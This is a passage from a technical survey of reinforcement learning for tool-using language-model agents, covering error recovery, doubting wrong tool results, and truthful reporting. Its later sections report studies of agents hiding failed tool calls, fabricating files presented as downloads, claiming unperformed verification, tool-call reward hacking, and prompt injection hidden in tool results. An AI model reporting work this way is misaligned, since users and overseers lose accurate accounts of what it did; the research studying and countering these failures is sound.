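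PaW also skips tokens that the model already predicts confidently and trains only on results of actions the model was unsure about. It reduces $\lambda$ as the agent succeeds more often. With GRPO, PaW raised a 1.5B model's success rate from 60.6% to 68.6% on the WebShop shopping task and from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld. On seven sets of search questions, it raised a 3B model's average only from 43.9% to 44.8% with GRPO, but from 41.2% to 44.2% with GiGPO. This is the most direct evidence on search engines, and it suggests a smaller and less consistent benefit. Learning to predict retrieved documents might also teach the model facts from them, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model searches better.

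Other methods change what the model predicts. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) points out that ECHO and PaW judge a prediction by how well it matches the real result. A predicted flight list could match almost everywhere and still get the one refund condition wrong. *Model What Matters* (2026) therefore uses the agent's later responses to select which parts of a result to predict, which here might be the fare conditions the agent goes on to discuss. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) builds its training targets from the model's own statements of what it understands and is unsure about, and reports better results than with literal prediction.

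For databases and booking systems, the case for training on results is strongest for the parts that can be predicted from the call, such as an error for a date in the past. There is little reason to train on individual rows, and Kakkar and colleagues' concern about memorization applies directly to them. A model trained to predict results also learns the server's faults. If an airline's server ignores the `refundable` filter, an accurate model will predict non-refundable fares in the filtered list. This helps the traveller only if the agent also learns to treat such a list as wrong.

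## Learning to recover from errors and doubt wrong results

When a tool call fails with an error message, the agent can use the message to correct the call. If the call fails silently, as when a flight search ignores the `refundable` filter, the agent has to find its own reason to doubt the result. Ordinary training gives little direct practice in either skill.

### Why a low reward teaches little about repair

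Suppose the agent sends the date as "next Friday" and gets an error that gives the required format, YYYY-MM-DD. A small model may repeat the same call until it runs out of turns. If all four attempts at the task end this way, GRPO has no signal, so it can encourage a repair only after the model has made one by chance. If one attempt corrects the date, the other three get a negative advantage, which makes "next Friday" less likely but doesn't indicate what to write instead. The model might switch to "12/11/2026".

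*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models completed BFCL's multi-turn tasks after at least one call had failed. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered in more than half of these cases, but Qwen3-8B did so in only about a fifth.

### Fission-GRPO step by step

Their method turns each failed call into a new exercise:

1. The model makes eight attempts at the next call in a recorded conversation. The trainer compares them with the reference call and applies an ordinary GRPO update.
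2. The trainer selects every attempt that has an invalid format or doesn't fully match the reference, and adds an error message to it. Invalid formats get a fixed message like a parser's. For other mistakes, a separate model with 32 billion parameters, the error simulator, compares the failed call with the reference and writes the message.
3. The conversation, the failed call and the message together become a new starting point. The trainer uses the most recent failures first, because the model's typical mistakes change as it learns.
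4. The model makes a fresh group of attempts from this point. The trainer scores them against the same reference and applies another GRPO update.

In the date example, all eight original attempts might fail and so provide no training signal. Once the model has seen the error message, perhaps three of eight new attempts contain `2026-12-11`. These three get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, so training now rewards correcting the date.

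Zhang and colleagues also trained models with the same generic message for every mistake, to separate the effect of the extra attempts from that of the diagnosis. The table shows accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

| Model | GRPO | Fission-GRPO, generic message | Fission-GRPO, specific message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.12% | 17.75% | 20.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.38% | 37.25% | 40.87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.75% | 44.00% | 46.75% |

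Most of the gain comes from the specific messages. GRPO with the same number of updates as Fission-GRPO reached only 41.75% with the 8B model, so more training doesn't explain the gain. The recovery rate after a failed call rose by 5.7 points on average, and success without any failed call rose by 1.75. In one file-handling task, the untrained model kept repeating an invalid command and the GRPO model made up a parameter, while the Fission-GRPO model searched for the missing file before trying again. Fission-GRPO's advantage over other RL methods is smaller. Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 44.88% with the 8B model and beat Fission-GRPO on two of the three τ²-bench domains.

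The error simulator's messages are more helpful than those of many real services. They are supposed to describe the fault without revealing the answer, but Zhang and colleagues' example, "parameter status expects value OPEN", reveals it. Two people rated 100 of the messages and judged 96% free of such leaks. The simulator also returns an error for a call with swapped cities. A real airline's service would accept that call, so the model learns to respond to a message it would never receive in that case.

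### Practising on deliberately broken calls

In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) prepared the mistakes in advance by breaking one call in each of a set of correct conversations. They either made the next call too early, repeated a call, chose another tool, or corrupted the arguments. A language model wrote the resulting error message and drafted a short diagnosis. Two annotators spent 18 days editing the diagnoses for about 5,000 conversations. The original call served as the correct repair.

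During RL, the model writes a diagnosis and then a call. The reward combines the diagnosis's similarity to the edited one with an exact match on the call, and it includes penalties for missing or extra parts. When this reward is close to zero, the trainer replaces it with a score for overall text similarity, so near misses still provide some signal.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B repaired a broken call from a separate test set at least once in one, three or five tries.

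| Method | One try | Three tries | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.7% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Instructions to reflect | 1.5% | 9.3% | 12.6% |
| SFT | 3.2% | 12.4% | 16.9% |
| RL | 4.7% | 20.5% | 26.4% |

RL worked best, but even then the first repair failed more than 95% of the time. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the training raised Llama's score from 5.12% to 7.12%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 11.00% to 14.88% and Qwen3-4B's from 16.25% to 20.75%. These gains are similar in size to Fission-GRPO's, but they are measured against untrained models, while Fission-GRPO's are measured against GRPO on the same data, so some of Su and colleagues' improvement may come from RL on tool calls in general. Their broken calls also stay the same throughout training, even after the model has stopped making those mistakes.

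Error messages invented by a language model may differ from real ones. *ReGRPO* (Zhang and Shou, 2026) avoids this problem for an agent that works with images by running slightly wrong tool calls and recording what comes back. For example, a text reader applied to a badly cropped receipt returns nothing. A stronger model then labels the type of error, cites the evidence and proposes a fix. During RL, a small penalty for each token of diagnosis discourages the agent from reflecting when nothing has gone wrong.

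Models may learn some ability to recover without practising on failed calls. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) repeated ToolRL's training of a 3B model but added duplicate tools, misleading tool descriptions and typing errors in the requests. They then tested the model with timeouts and other temporary errors, which the training had not included. It regained about 27% of the accuracy that the original ToolRL model lost to such errors, and its accuracy without disturbances was unchanged. However, the test gives full credit for trying the right tool again, so it mainly measures persistence.

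### Wrong results that look sound

Persistence doesn't help if the agent doesn't notice an error. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models by altering the part of a tool result that mattered for the answer. For example, they replaced the German chancellor's name in a web search result with that of Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the agent's answer used the false content. The *override rate* is the same share among only the questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool.

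| Tool | False content | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | An outdated or easily confused answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another model that summarizes documents | A false main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | Numbers scaled up or down by a factor of up to two, half of them with the wrong sign | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adopting a false search result can be reasonable, because an agent searches for what it doesn't know, and the web may be more up to date than its memory. The override rate is more worrying. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered pages. In a smaller test, four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted the false answer about half the time and had override rates of 33% to 40%.

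These alterations were designed to deceive, but in the ToolGate experiments described earlier, Liu and colleagues also looked at errors that a vision agent's tools made on their own. When the agent's answer was right before the call and the tool result was wrong, the answer became wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This figure is rough because two automatic annotations differed on about a third of the calls.

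Agents often noticed the conflict and used the false result anyway. In the code interpreter runs where two Qwen models adopted a wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict at least 88% of the time and the correct value at least 64% of the time. But across all the models' search and code runs with false answers, only 4.2% of the answers warned the user. The source of a number also seemed to matter. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when the numbers came from the code interpreter, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The conversations differed in other ways, such as which tools were available, so the source may not explain the whole difference.

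### When a check changes the answer

An agent can resolve a doubt about a result only if it can get better evidence. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, built data-analysis tasks that provide such evidence. The agent answers questions about small tables, and a program alters the tools' outputs but not the tables themselves. For example, when the agent is asked which store had the highest revenue, a tool might return the correct amount with the wrong store. The agent can find this mistake by reading the table's rows, but not by judging whether the amount is plausible.

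On 118 tasks, a GPT model ran in three different agent frameworks. The altered results reduced its success rate from 99% to 67%, from 98% to 59% and from 92% to 66%. Tao and Yin then compared several remedies using Claude Haiku 4.5, altering only the first relevant result in each run:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| A second, independent attempt | 100% |
| A second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% |
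| The same, with a checklist of common errors | 97% |

The plain second attempt worked because the tools were returning correct results by then. The verification methods may have done just as well, because the automatic scorer was too strict with them. On 20 tasks that people also scored, the simple verification method got 80% from the automatic scorer and 100% from the people.

When later results could be wrong too, checking often failed. In 1,572 runs with repeated alterations, the scorer found 101 cases where the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of them, every such check also returned altered data. In each of the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but the scorer could identify the right answer in the returned data in only one case. These failures seem to come mostly from a lack of good evidence. A smaller experiment on public tables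 supports this. Agents that reviewed their first attempt were right 47 times out of 48 with correct data and were never right with altered data.

Agents may also fail to check results when they could. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) altered one tool result in each of 31 maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%, compared with 100% when the results were correct. Requiring a review before the final answer brought both back to 100%. With an optional verification tool, they solved between 79% and 85%, because they seldom used it. They used one such tool, a fresh copy of the model, in only 7 of 54 runs. The problems were easy enough to solve without tools, and in 11 of the 55 runs with a required review, the agent repeated the call and got the correct value.

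### Instructions, labels and further training

Yang and colleagues tested whether agents could learn to resist false results without losing accuracy on sound ones. They first gave six models extra instructions. Each cell shows accuracy with sound results, then how often the model adopted false ones.

| Instruction | Web search | Summaries | Code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% / 75.4% | 68.1% / 39.0% | 99.8% / 40.2% |
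| Compare results with what you know | 90.9% / 67.6% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 100.0% / 31.2% |
| Check conflicts with more calls | 94.2% / 70.0% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 93.3% / 72.0% | 66.4% / 38.0% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption most for searches and summaries, but it also lowered accuracy on those tasks by three to four points. Asking for more calls barely lowered accuracy but helped little with web searches, which makes sense because the false answer to each question was fixed in advance and a second search could return it again.

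Labels on the search results helped slightly. Naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, reduced adoption from 75.4% to between 71% and 72%. Marking the results as having low reliability reduced it to 70.3%, while marking them as highly reliable left it almost unchanged at 74.9%. Yang and colleagues tested the labels only on false results, so it is unclear how many correct answers would be lost if accurate results were mistakenly labeled "low". Using the label in practice would also require knowing which results are unreliable.

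A program can check results for the agent, but it may reject good ones. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes a check that fetches each result twice and withholds it if the two versions share too few words. With 30% of results corrupted, the check accepted no corrupted results, but it accepted only 527 of 1,043 results overall (51%). This is close to the 49% expected if both versions must be uncorrupted (0.7 × 0.7), so the check probably discarded about three in ten good results. On HotpotQA, it raised a Qwen model's F1 score by 0.5 to 5.9 points, depending on the corruption rate, and lowered a Llama model's by 1.7 to 4.8. Telling the models to be sceptical raised both models' scores, by 1.4 to 5.7 points.

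Further training was also disappointing. Yang and colleagues trained three models on questions with synthetic search results. SFT used successful runs, including some where the agent had resisted a false result. Direct preference optimization used pairs of responses to the same false result and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it. GRPO rewarded correct answers whether the search results were sound or false. The cells again show accuracy with sound results and how often the models adopted false ones.

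| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% / 83.1% | 94.5% / 68.8% | 95.5% / 67.2% |
| SFT with examples of resisting | 90.7% / 78.6% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 91.9% / 71.6% |
| Preference optimization | 91.1% / 78.4% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 95.2% / 66.1% |
| GRPO | 92.1% / 80.6% | 94.7% / 71.3% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

Only preference optimization reduced adoption of false answers in all three models, and by less than five points. GRPO preserved accuracy but slightly increased adoption in two of them. One possible reason is that the questions gave the models little reason for doubt. If the model doesn't know the answer and every page agrees on a false one, a correct answer is mostly luck, and rewarding it teaches the model little about which pages to trust.

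More information is available for detecting wrong results when the model can do the task itself. In the code interpreter tasks, a simple classifier could identify false numbers almost perfectly from a model's internal activations, even though the model often went on to use them. Shifting the activations in the corresponding direction made the models use false numbers less often, but answers became more accurate mainly in one of the three models. The strongest shift also lowered accuracy in all three when the tool's results were correct.

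### Training on altered results with known answers

To reward an agent for handling a bad result well, the trainer has to know what the right response is. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, COVERT, that ensures this by starting from a simple task whose correct call, result and answer are already known. COVERT then changes one part of the task and records what should stay the same.

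Some changes leave the correct call and answer intact, so a program can compare the agent's output with them. For example, COVERT might put the list of flights inside a long server log, change its format, or add tools that look relevant but aren't. Other changes make the original answer inappropriate. If COVERT replaces the list with a connection error or incorrect content, the agent should report the problem instead of inventing flights. In these cases, a 7-billion-parameter language model judges the response, using the correct call and a label for the kind of change. For both kinds of change, the correctness score is 0 or 1, and the reward also includes a format score.

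Training with GRPO on these tasks improved a 14B model from 56.5% to 59.9% on BFCL and from 53.0% to 59.3% on ACEBench. A 7B model improved from 54.1% to 57.2% on BFCL and from 42.6% to 51.2% on ACEBench. Its largest gain, 14.2 points, was in the ACEBench category that Xu and colleagues describe as covering noisy and erroneous results. Neither model improved on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which is unsurprising because COVERT's tools return prepared results and don't track a changing state. The gains also combine the effects of several kinds of change, so they don't show how much the models learned from the wrong results alone. Xu and colleagues also didn't systematically check whether people agree with the judge.

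COVERT alters tasks before training starts. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead disturbs tool results while the agent is working, using errors, missing parts, misleading content or irrelevant details. It also makes some simulated users vague or inconsistent. At most half of the attempts at each task include these disturbances, and the trainer adds more only when the agent succeeds almost as often with them as without them.

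Chen and colleagues calculate the advantages separately for disturbed and undisturbed attempts, which gives the agent more credit for succeeding despite a bad result and a smaller penalty for failing after one. Suppose three of four undisturbed attempts succeed, but only one of four disturbed attempts does. In a single group, every success would get +1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, the disturbed success gets +1.73 and each undisturbed success +0.58, while each disturbed failure gets only −0.58.

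On a benchmark with similar disturbances, an 8B model trained this way averaged 25.9% over six kinds of task, compared with 22.1% for the same RL method in an undisturbed environment. A 32B model averaged 32.1%, compared with 27.5%. Chen and colleagues also report gains on ordinary benchmarks. Adding failures at random can instead reduce performance. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3B model tolerated a low rate of failed calls during training, but when 10% of calls failed, it did worse even when tested with reliable tools.

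### Too much doubt

An agent trained on bad results may start to distrust good ones, especially if the bad results contain no clue that they were altered. If COVERT changed a fare from $214 to $189 and the agent had no other source for the price, rewarding it for objecting would teach it to object to any fare. Training therefore needs false results that the agent can detect, for example by reading another record, and correct results that it has to accept. COVERT's messy but correct results help because an agent that dismissed them would get no credit for correctness. Even so, the 14B model's score on BFCL's test of recognizing when a tool is relevant fell from 83.3% to 72.2%, while the 7B model's score stayed the same.

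Even a low rate of false alarms can matter when most results are correct. In the maths experiment, the required review led each model to challenge a correct result in 1 of 31 problems, or 3.2%. If 20 of 1,000 results are wrong and an agent doubts 3.2% of the correct ones, it will raise about 31 false alarms but can catch at most 20 real errors. A false alarm does little harm if the agent responds by searching again, and Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi saw no loss of accuracy. It does the traveller more harm if the agent refuses to book or replaces a correct fare with a guess.

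A tool result can also contain instructions, such as text on a web page telling the agent to ignore the user. The agent should treat this text as data. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses RL to teach a model to rank instructions by source, with those in tool results last. Each exercise pairs a simple instruction with a conflicting one from a less trusted source, and a short program checks whether the model followed the more trusted one. Since a model could score well by refusing everything, OpenAI designed the exercises so that no such shortcut works on all of them. The trained model was better at resisting instructions hidden in tool results on two benchmarks, and it didn't generally refuse more harmless requests. However, its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

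## Learning to use results and report them truthfully

An agent can make a correct call, get a correct result and still give a wrong answer, as when the agent in the flight example presented a non-refundable fare as refundable. It can also leave the result out of its answer, or describe flights even though the search failed.

### Skipped, ignored and invented results

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, gave 19 models 1,000 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the result deliberately contradicts what a model probably remembers, for example with an unexpected share price. The model can therefore give the expected answer only by using the result. The other 250 questions need no tool. A rule-based program and two language models vote on a label for each answer. There are four kinds of tool-use failure:

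- *Tool-skip*: the model makes no valid call although the question needs one.
- *Result-ignore*: the model calls the tool but doesn't use the returned data.
- *Output-fabrication*: the model calls the tool but adds invented data that the result doesn't contain.
- *Unnecessary tool use*: the model calls a tool on a question that needs none.

The table shows eight of the models. The last column covers the 250 questions that don't need tools, and the rest cover the other 750.

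| Model | Correct use | Skipped | Ignored | Invented | Needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
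| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

On questions that needed a tool, failing to call it was the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which ignored the results of 38% of the calls it made. GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen2.5 72B used tools correctly about equally often, but GPT-5.4 Mini ignored results more than twice as often, while Qwen skipped more calls. Rewarding tool calls would therefore help GPT-5.4 Mini less than Qwen. The two Llama models called tools on most questions that didn't need one, so frequent calling doesn't show that a model uses the results.

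How often models ignore results also varies by subject. Soni found that, excluding the two Llama models, the median model ignored 12.24% of results in finance but only 0.68% in cybersecurity. In finance, a remembered share price or market value may look as plausible as the returned one. Both percentages come from the rule-based program alone, which can miss a correct paraphrase, so the true rates may be lower.

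### Combining many results

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test than repeating one returned value. It has 1,000 tasks on 36 real Model Context Protocol servers, and nearly every task needs more than one server. The reference solutions average almost ten calls. A language model compares the agent's final answer with the task's list of facts that a correct answer should contain, and the agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit.

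The best of 20 models passed 82.2% of the tasks. An automated diagnosis assigned one main cause to each of about 6,900 failures. Bandi and colleagues classify 36.7% of these as tool-related, such as a malformed call or the wrong tool, and 63.3% as cognitive. The table breaks down the cognitive failures and compares two successive Claude models.

| Main cause of failure | All 20 models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
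|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 18.7% | 36.3% | 3.8% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% | 14.0% | 13.9% |
| Combined the evidence wrongly | 12.0% | 8.7% | 25.0% |
| Misread a result | 7.6% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Invented facts | 4.1% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Made a logical error | 4.1% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| Broke a constraint | 1.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Any tool-related cause | 36.7% | 28.5% | 34.6% |

More than half of the 63.3% comes from stopping too early and misunderstanding the task, which are often broader problems than failing to use results. The four causes that most clearly concern evidence the agent already had (wrong combination, misreading, invention and faulty logic) account for 27.8% of all failures.

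Those four causes accounted for 47% of failures for the newer Claude model, Opus 4.7, compared with 19% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 also failed slightly less often, but that explains little of the rise, because these errors grew from about 4% to about 10% of all tasks. Opus 4.7 rarely stopped too early, and an agent that keeps working collects more evidence and so has more opportunities to combine it wrongly.

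### Full marks without reading the results

Training can encourage an agent to call tools without using the results. A common reward for search agents is

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{correct}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ checks the structure of the output and $R_{\text{correct}}$ compares the final answer with a known one. Suppose the question is which state Denver is in. One attempt searches, reads a page and answers Colorado. Another makes a pointless search, ignores the pages and answers Colorado from memory. Both get full marks, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this *tool-call hacking*: the model earns a high reward although its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools returned.

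The reward does favour reading tool results when the model can't answer from memory, as with next Friday's fares. The amount of tool-call hacking it encourages should therefore depend on the training questions. Questions about well-known facts are the riskiest, because the model can often answer them correctly without any evidence.

Rewarding an agent for making the right calls doesn't ensure that it uses the results well or reports them truthfully. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B agent to find suitable tools in a large library and then use them. One part of the reward gives up to 0.1 for finding the reference tools, up to 0.4 for calling them successfully, and a further score for the answer. An agent that successfully makes all the expected calls earns 0.5 from the first two terms, whatever it does with the results.

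Yue and colleagues compared two ways of combining this reward with others for the format and the plan. On ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks with many APIs, adding the rewards before normalizing them gave better coverage of the reference tools than normalizing each one separately (46.5% against 42.5%), but a lower success rate (47.0% against 49.7%). They also multiplied the reward for a good plan by the answer score, so that a plan earned nothing when the answer failed. Without this step, success fell to 40.6%.

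### Proof-of-Use, step by step

Ma and colleagues instead reward the agent for showing which evidence it used. Each page or paragraph that a tool returns has an identifier. Before the agent continues its reasoning, it must state whether the latest result was helpful and, if so, list the identifiers of the useful items. A program can then look up the exact text that the agent cited. The reward has three parts.

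The citation reward, $R_{\text{cite}}$, is the average score over all steps after the first, or 0 if the agent never used a tool. A step scores +1 if the statement parses, the cited identifiers exist, and the verdict fits the citations. A "yes" must come with at least one identifier and a "no" with none. Otherwise, the step scores −1. This reward makes evidence traceable, but an agent can cite a page and still answer from memory.

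**Sensitivity to altered evidence.** The trainer picks one correctly cited step, alters the tool result and measures how the model's verdict changes. Let $q$ be the probability of "yes" with the real result and $q'$ the probability with the altered one.

$$R_{\text{alter}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the verdict was "yes"} \\ q' - q & \text{if the verdict was "no"} \end{cases}$$

When the model answers "yes", the trainer replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.20, the reward is 0.70. If it falls only to 0.85, the reward is 0.05, because the verdict hardly depended on the evidence. When the model answers "no", the trainer inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the reward is higher if "yes" becomes more likely.

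This test doesn't check whether the final answer changes, so a model could learn to judge relevance well and still ignore the evidence when it answers. The inserted passages also don't have to be true, so the second case can reward a model for rating a plausible falsehood as helpful. That may be harmless if "helpful" only means relevant, but it doesn't train the model to question a source.

**The answer.** Two scores from a judge model contribute to this part:

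$$R_{\text{answer}} = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}$$

$R_{\text{support}}$ measures how far the cited evidence supports the answer, and $R_{\text{correct}}$ measures how well the answer matches the known one. The weight is $\alpha = \sigma(\kappa(\tau - \bar c))$, where $\bar c$ is a running average of correctness, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\kappa$ determines how sharply the weight changes, and $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. As the model gets more answers right, $\alpha$ falls and correctness counts for more.

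The total reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the basic format is wrong. Training starts with SFT on runs generated by GPT-5 and continues with GRPO.

The table shows the average for 7B models over seven sets of search questions. DeepResearcher+ is an earlier kind of search agent that Ma and colleagues retrained with the same tools, using only format and answer rewards.

| Training | Answers judged correct | Word overlap with the known answer (F1) |
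|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher+ | 60.2% | 52.6 |
| Proof-of-Use, SFT only | 41.9% | 35.5 |
| Proof-of-Use, SFT and RL | 67.4% | 57.2 |

Copying the GPT-5 runs was clearly not enough. The comparison with DeepResearcher+ is less certain, because the SFT stage may have given Proof-of-Use a better starting point for RL. In further tests, removing $R_{\text{support}}$ made training unstable and often caused it to collapse. Altering two steps per run instead of one improved the final result.

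Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the answers depend more on the evidence. The choice of tools, which Ma and colleagues also cite, doesn't prove it either, because an agent can favour one tool and still read its results. DeepResearcher+ made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that reads pages, while the Proof-of-Use agent spread its calls more evenly. Their most direct test replaced the text of a tool result with the single word "content". In the published example, the older agent wrote that it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent but don't report how often each response occurred.

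### False reports about failed tools

When a tool returns nothing usable, the agent should tell the user. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether 11 models do so on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine and economics. They define *upward deception* with a function $\Phi$ that gives 1 for success at the goal $g$ and 0 for failure:

$$\Phi(\text{final report}, g) > \Phi(\text{run}, g)$$

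A report meets the definition if it indicates success but the run failed. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and an agent that openly guesses or uses another source counts as honest. GPT-5 judged the answers.

| Situation | Dishonest outcome | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
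| The file lacks the needed information | Answers without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| There is no tool for downloading a file | Doesn't report the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Doesn't report the failed download | about 60% | 0–82.5% |

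In the last two situations, agents also wrote a file themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download, in 22% and about 45% of cases respectively. Judging by the logs, agents often had evidence of the failure. In one run, the agent gave a specific dose for a drug after its log recorded that it had found none.

Guo and colleagues suspect that training favours answers that look complete and that tool errors are too weak a signal to stop the agent. They didn't test this by training a model, but GRPO's arithmetic shows how it could happen. Suppose a broken tool makes a question with four options unanswerable, and the reward checks only the final choice. Four of eight attempts report the failure and four guess, one of them correctly. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven attempts, including the honest reports, get −0.38 each. The four guesses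 average +0.38.

The form of the request also had a large effect. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, which left little room to report a problem. For three models, removing this requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report any problem lowered their rates from 64–83% to 25–50%.

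A more direct remedy is to reward honest reports. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In some of these tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes. OpenAI warns that RL can otherwise teach models to trick fallible graders, because a successful trick earns a high reward.

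| OpenAI's test | Deceptive answers, o3 | Deceptive answers, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The two models differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole improvement. The tests also resemble the training tasks. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 never hid that a file didn't exist, and when it wrote a substitute, it labelled the text as synthetic. But it failed to report the problem in 62.5% of tasks where the file reader was broken and 72.5% of tasks where it had no download tool. Rewarding a model for being honest about some failures evidently doesn't guarantee that it will report other kinds.

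OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a broader measure that covers all kinds of work, including conversations where no tool failed. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol write the final reply again. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI also observed false reports during internal use. In one case, the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it hadn't.

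Flaky Tools, the card's test with unreliable tools, measures whether another model can detect dishonesty by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. Detection was less successful than for GPT-5.5. In the missed cases that OpenAI reviewed, the reasoning often included a statement that the tools were unavailable, and sometimes a plan to disclose this, but the final answer could still present unverified work as finished. A reward for honest reporting therefore has to be based on both the final answer and the record of what the tools returned.

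### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the tool results and true if it agrees with the facts. When a result is wrong, an answer that repeats it is faithful but false. Yang and colleagues' experiments in the previous section counted adopting a false result as a failure, whereas ToolFailBench counts rejecting one as a failure. Its results are deliberately unlikely, and a model that replaces an invented share price with the real one is labeled as ignoring the result. The model also can't make another call to check the price. A high score on ToolFailBench is therefore evidence of faithfulness, but not evidence that the model would notice a faulty tool.

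Simulated tools raise the same difficulty in training. In ParaAgent's environment, a language model generates any results that aren't already stored, so an answer that is faithful to those results might describe a flight that doesn't exist. Checking that answer against the real timetable would penalize the agent for a flight the simulator made up.

In Proof-of-Use, $R_{\text{support}}$ rewards faithfulness and $R_{\text{correct}}$ rewards truth. The table shows how they interact in three invented runs with valid citations. The assumed value of $R_{\text{alter}}$ is 0.70 for the two runs that depend on the page and 0.05 for the one that doesn't.

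| Run | Format and answer only, $\lambda$ = 0.2 | Proof-of-Use, $\alpha$ = 0.9 | Proof-of-Use, $\alpha$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, supported by the page | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Right answer from memory, unsupported by the cited page | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Wrong answer, copied faithfully from a false page | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The usual reward is the same for the first two runs. Proof-of-Use gives them different rewards, but early in training, when $\alpha$ is high, it rewards a false answer copied faithfully from a page almost as much as a true answer supported by the evidence. In a GRPO group of these three runs, copying the false page would get a positive advantage at first and a negative one later.

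A reward for faithfulness and a reward for truth have different limits, so neither can replace the other. The faithfulness reward needs only the tool results and a judge, so it can cover questions without a known answer, but it does not catch silent failures, in which a tool returns a wrong result without an error message. The truth reward needs a reliable answer key, and it can penalize an agent that could not have known its source was wrong.

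Training an agent to report failures honestly takes an additional reward, because the user may also want to know what the agent did. If a flight search times out and the agent guesses a fare of $214 but says the airline's site listed it, that claim is false even if the fare is correct. A trainer can check such claims against the log of tool calls and results, even when nobody knows the correct fare.
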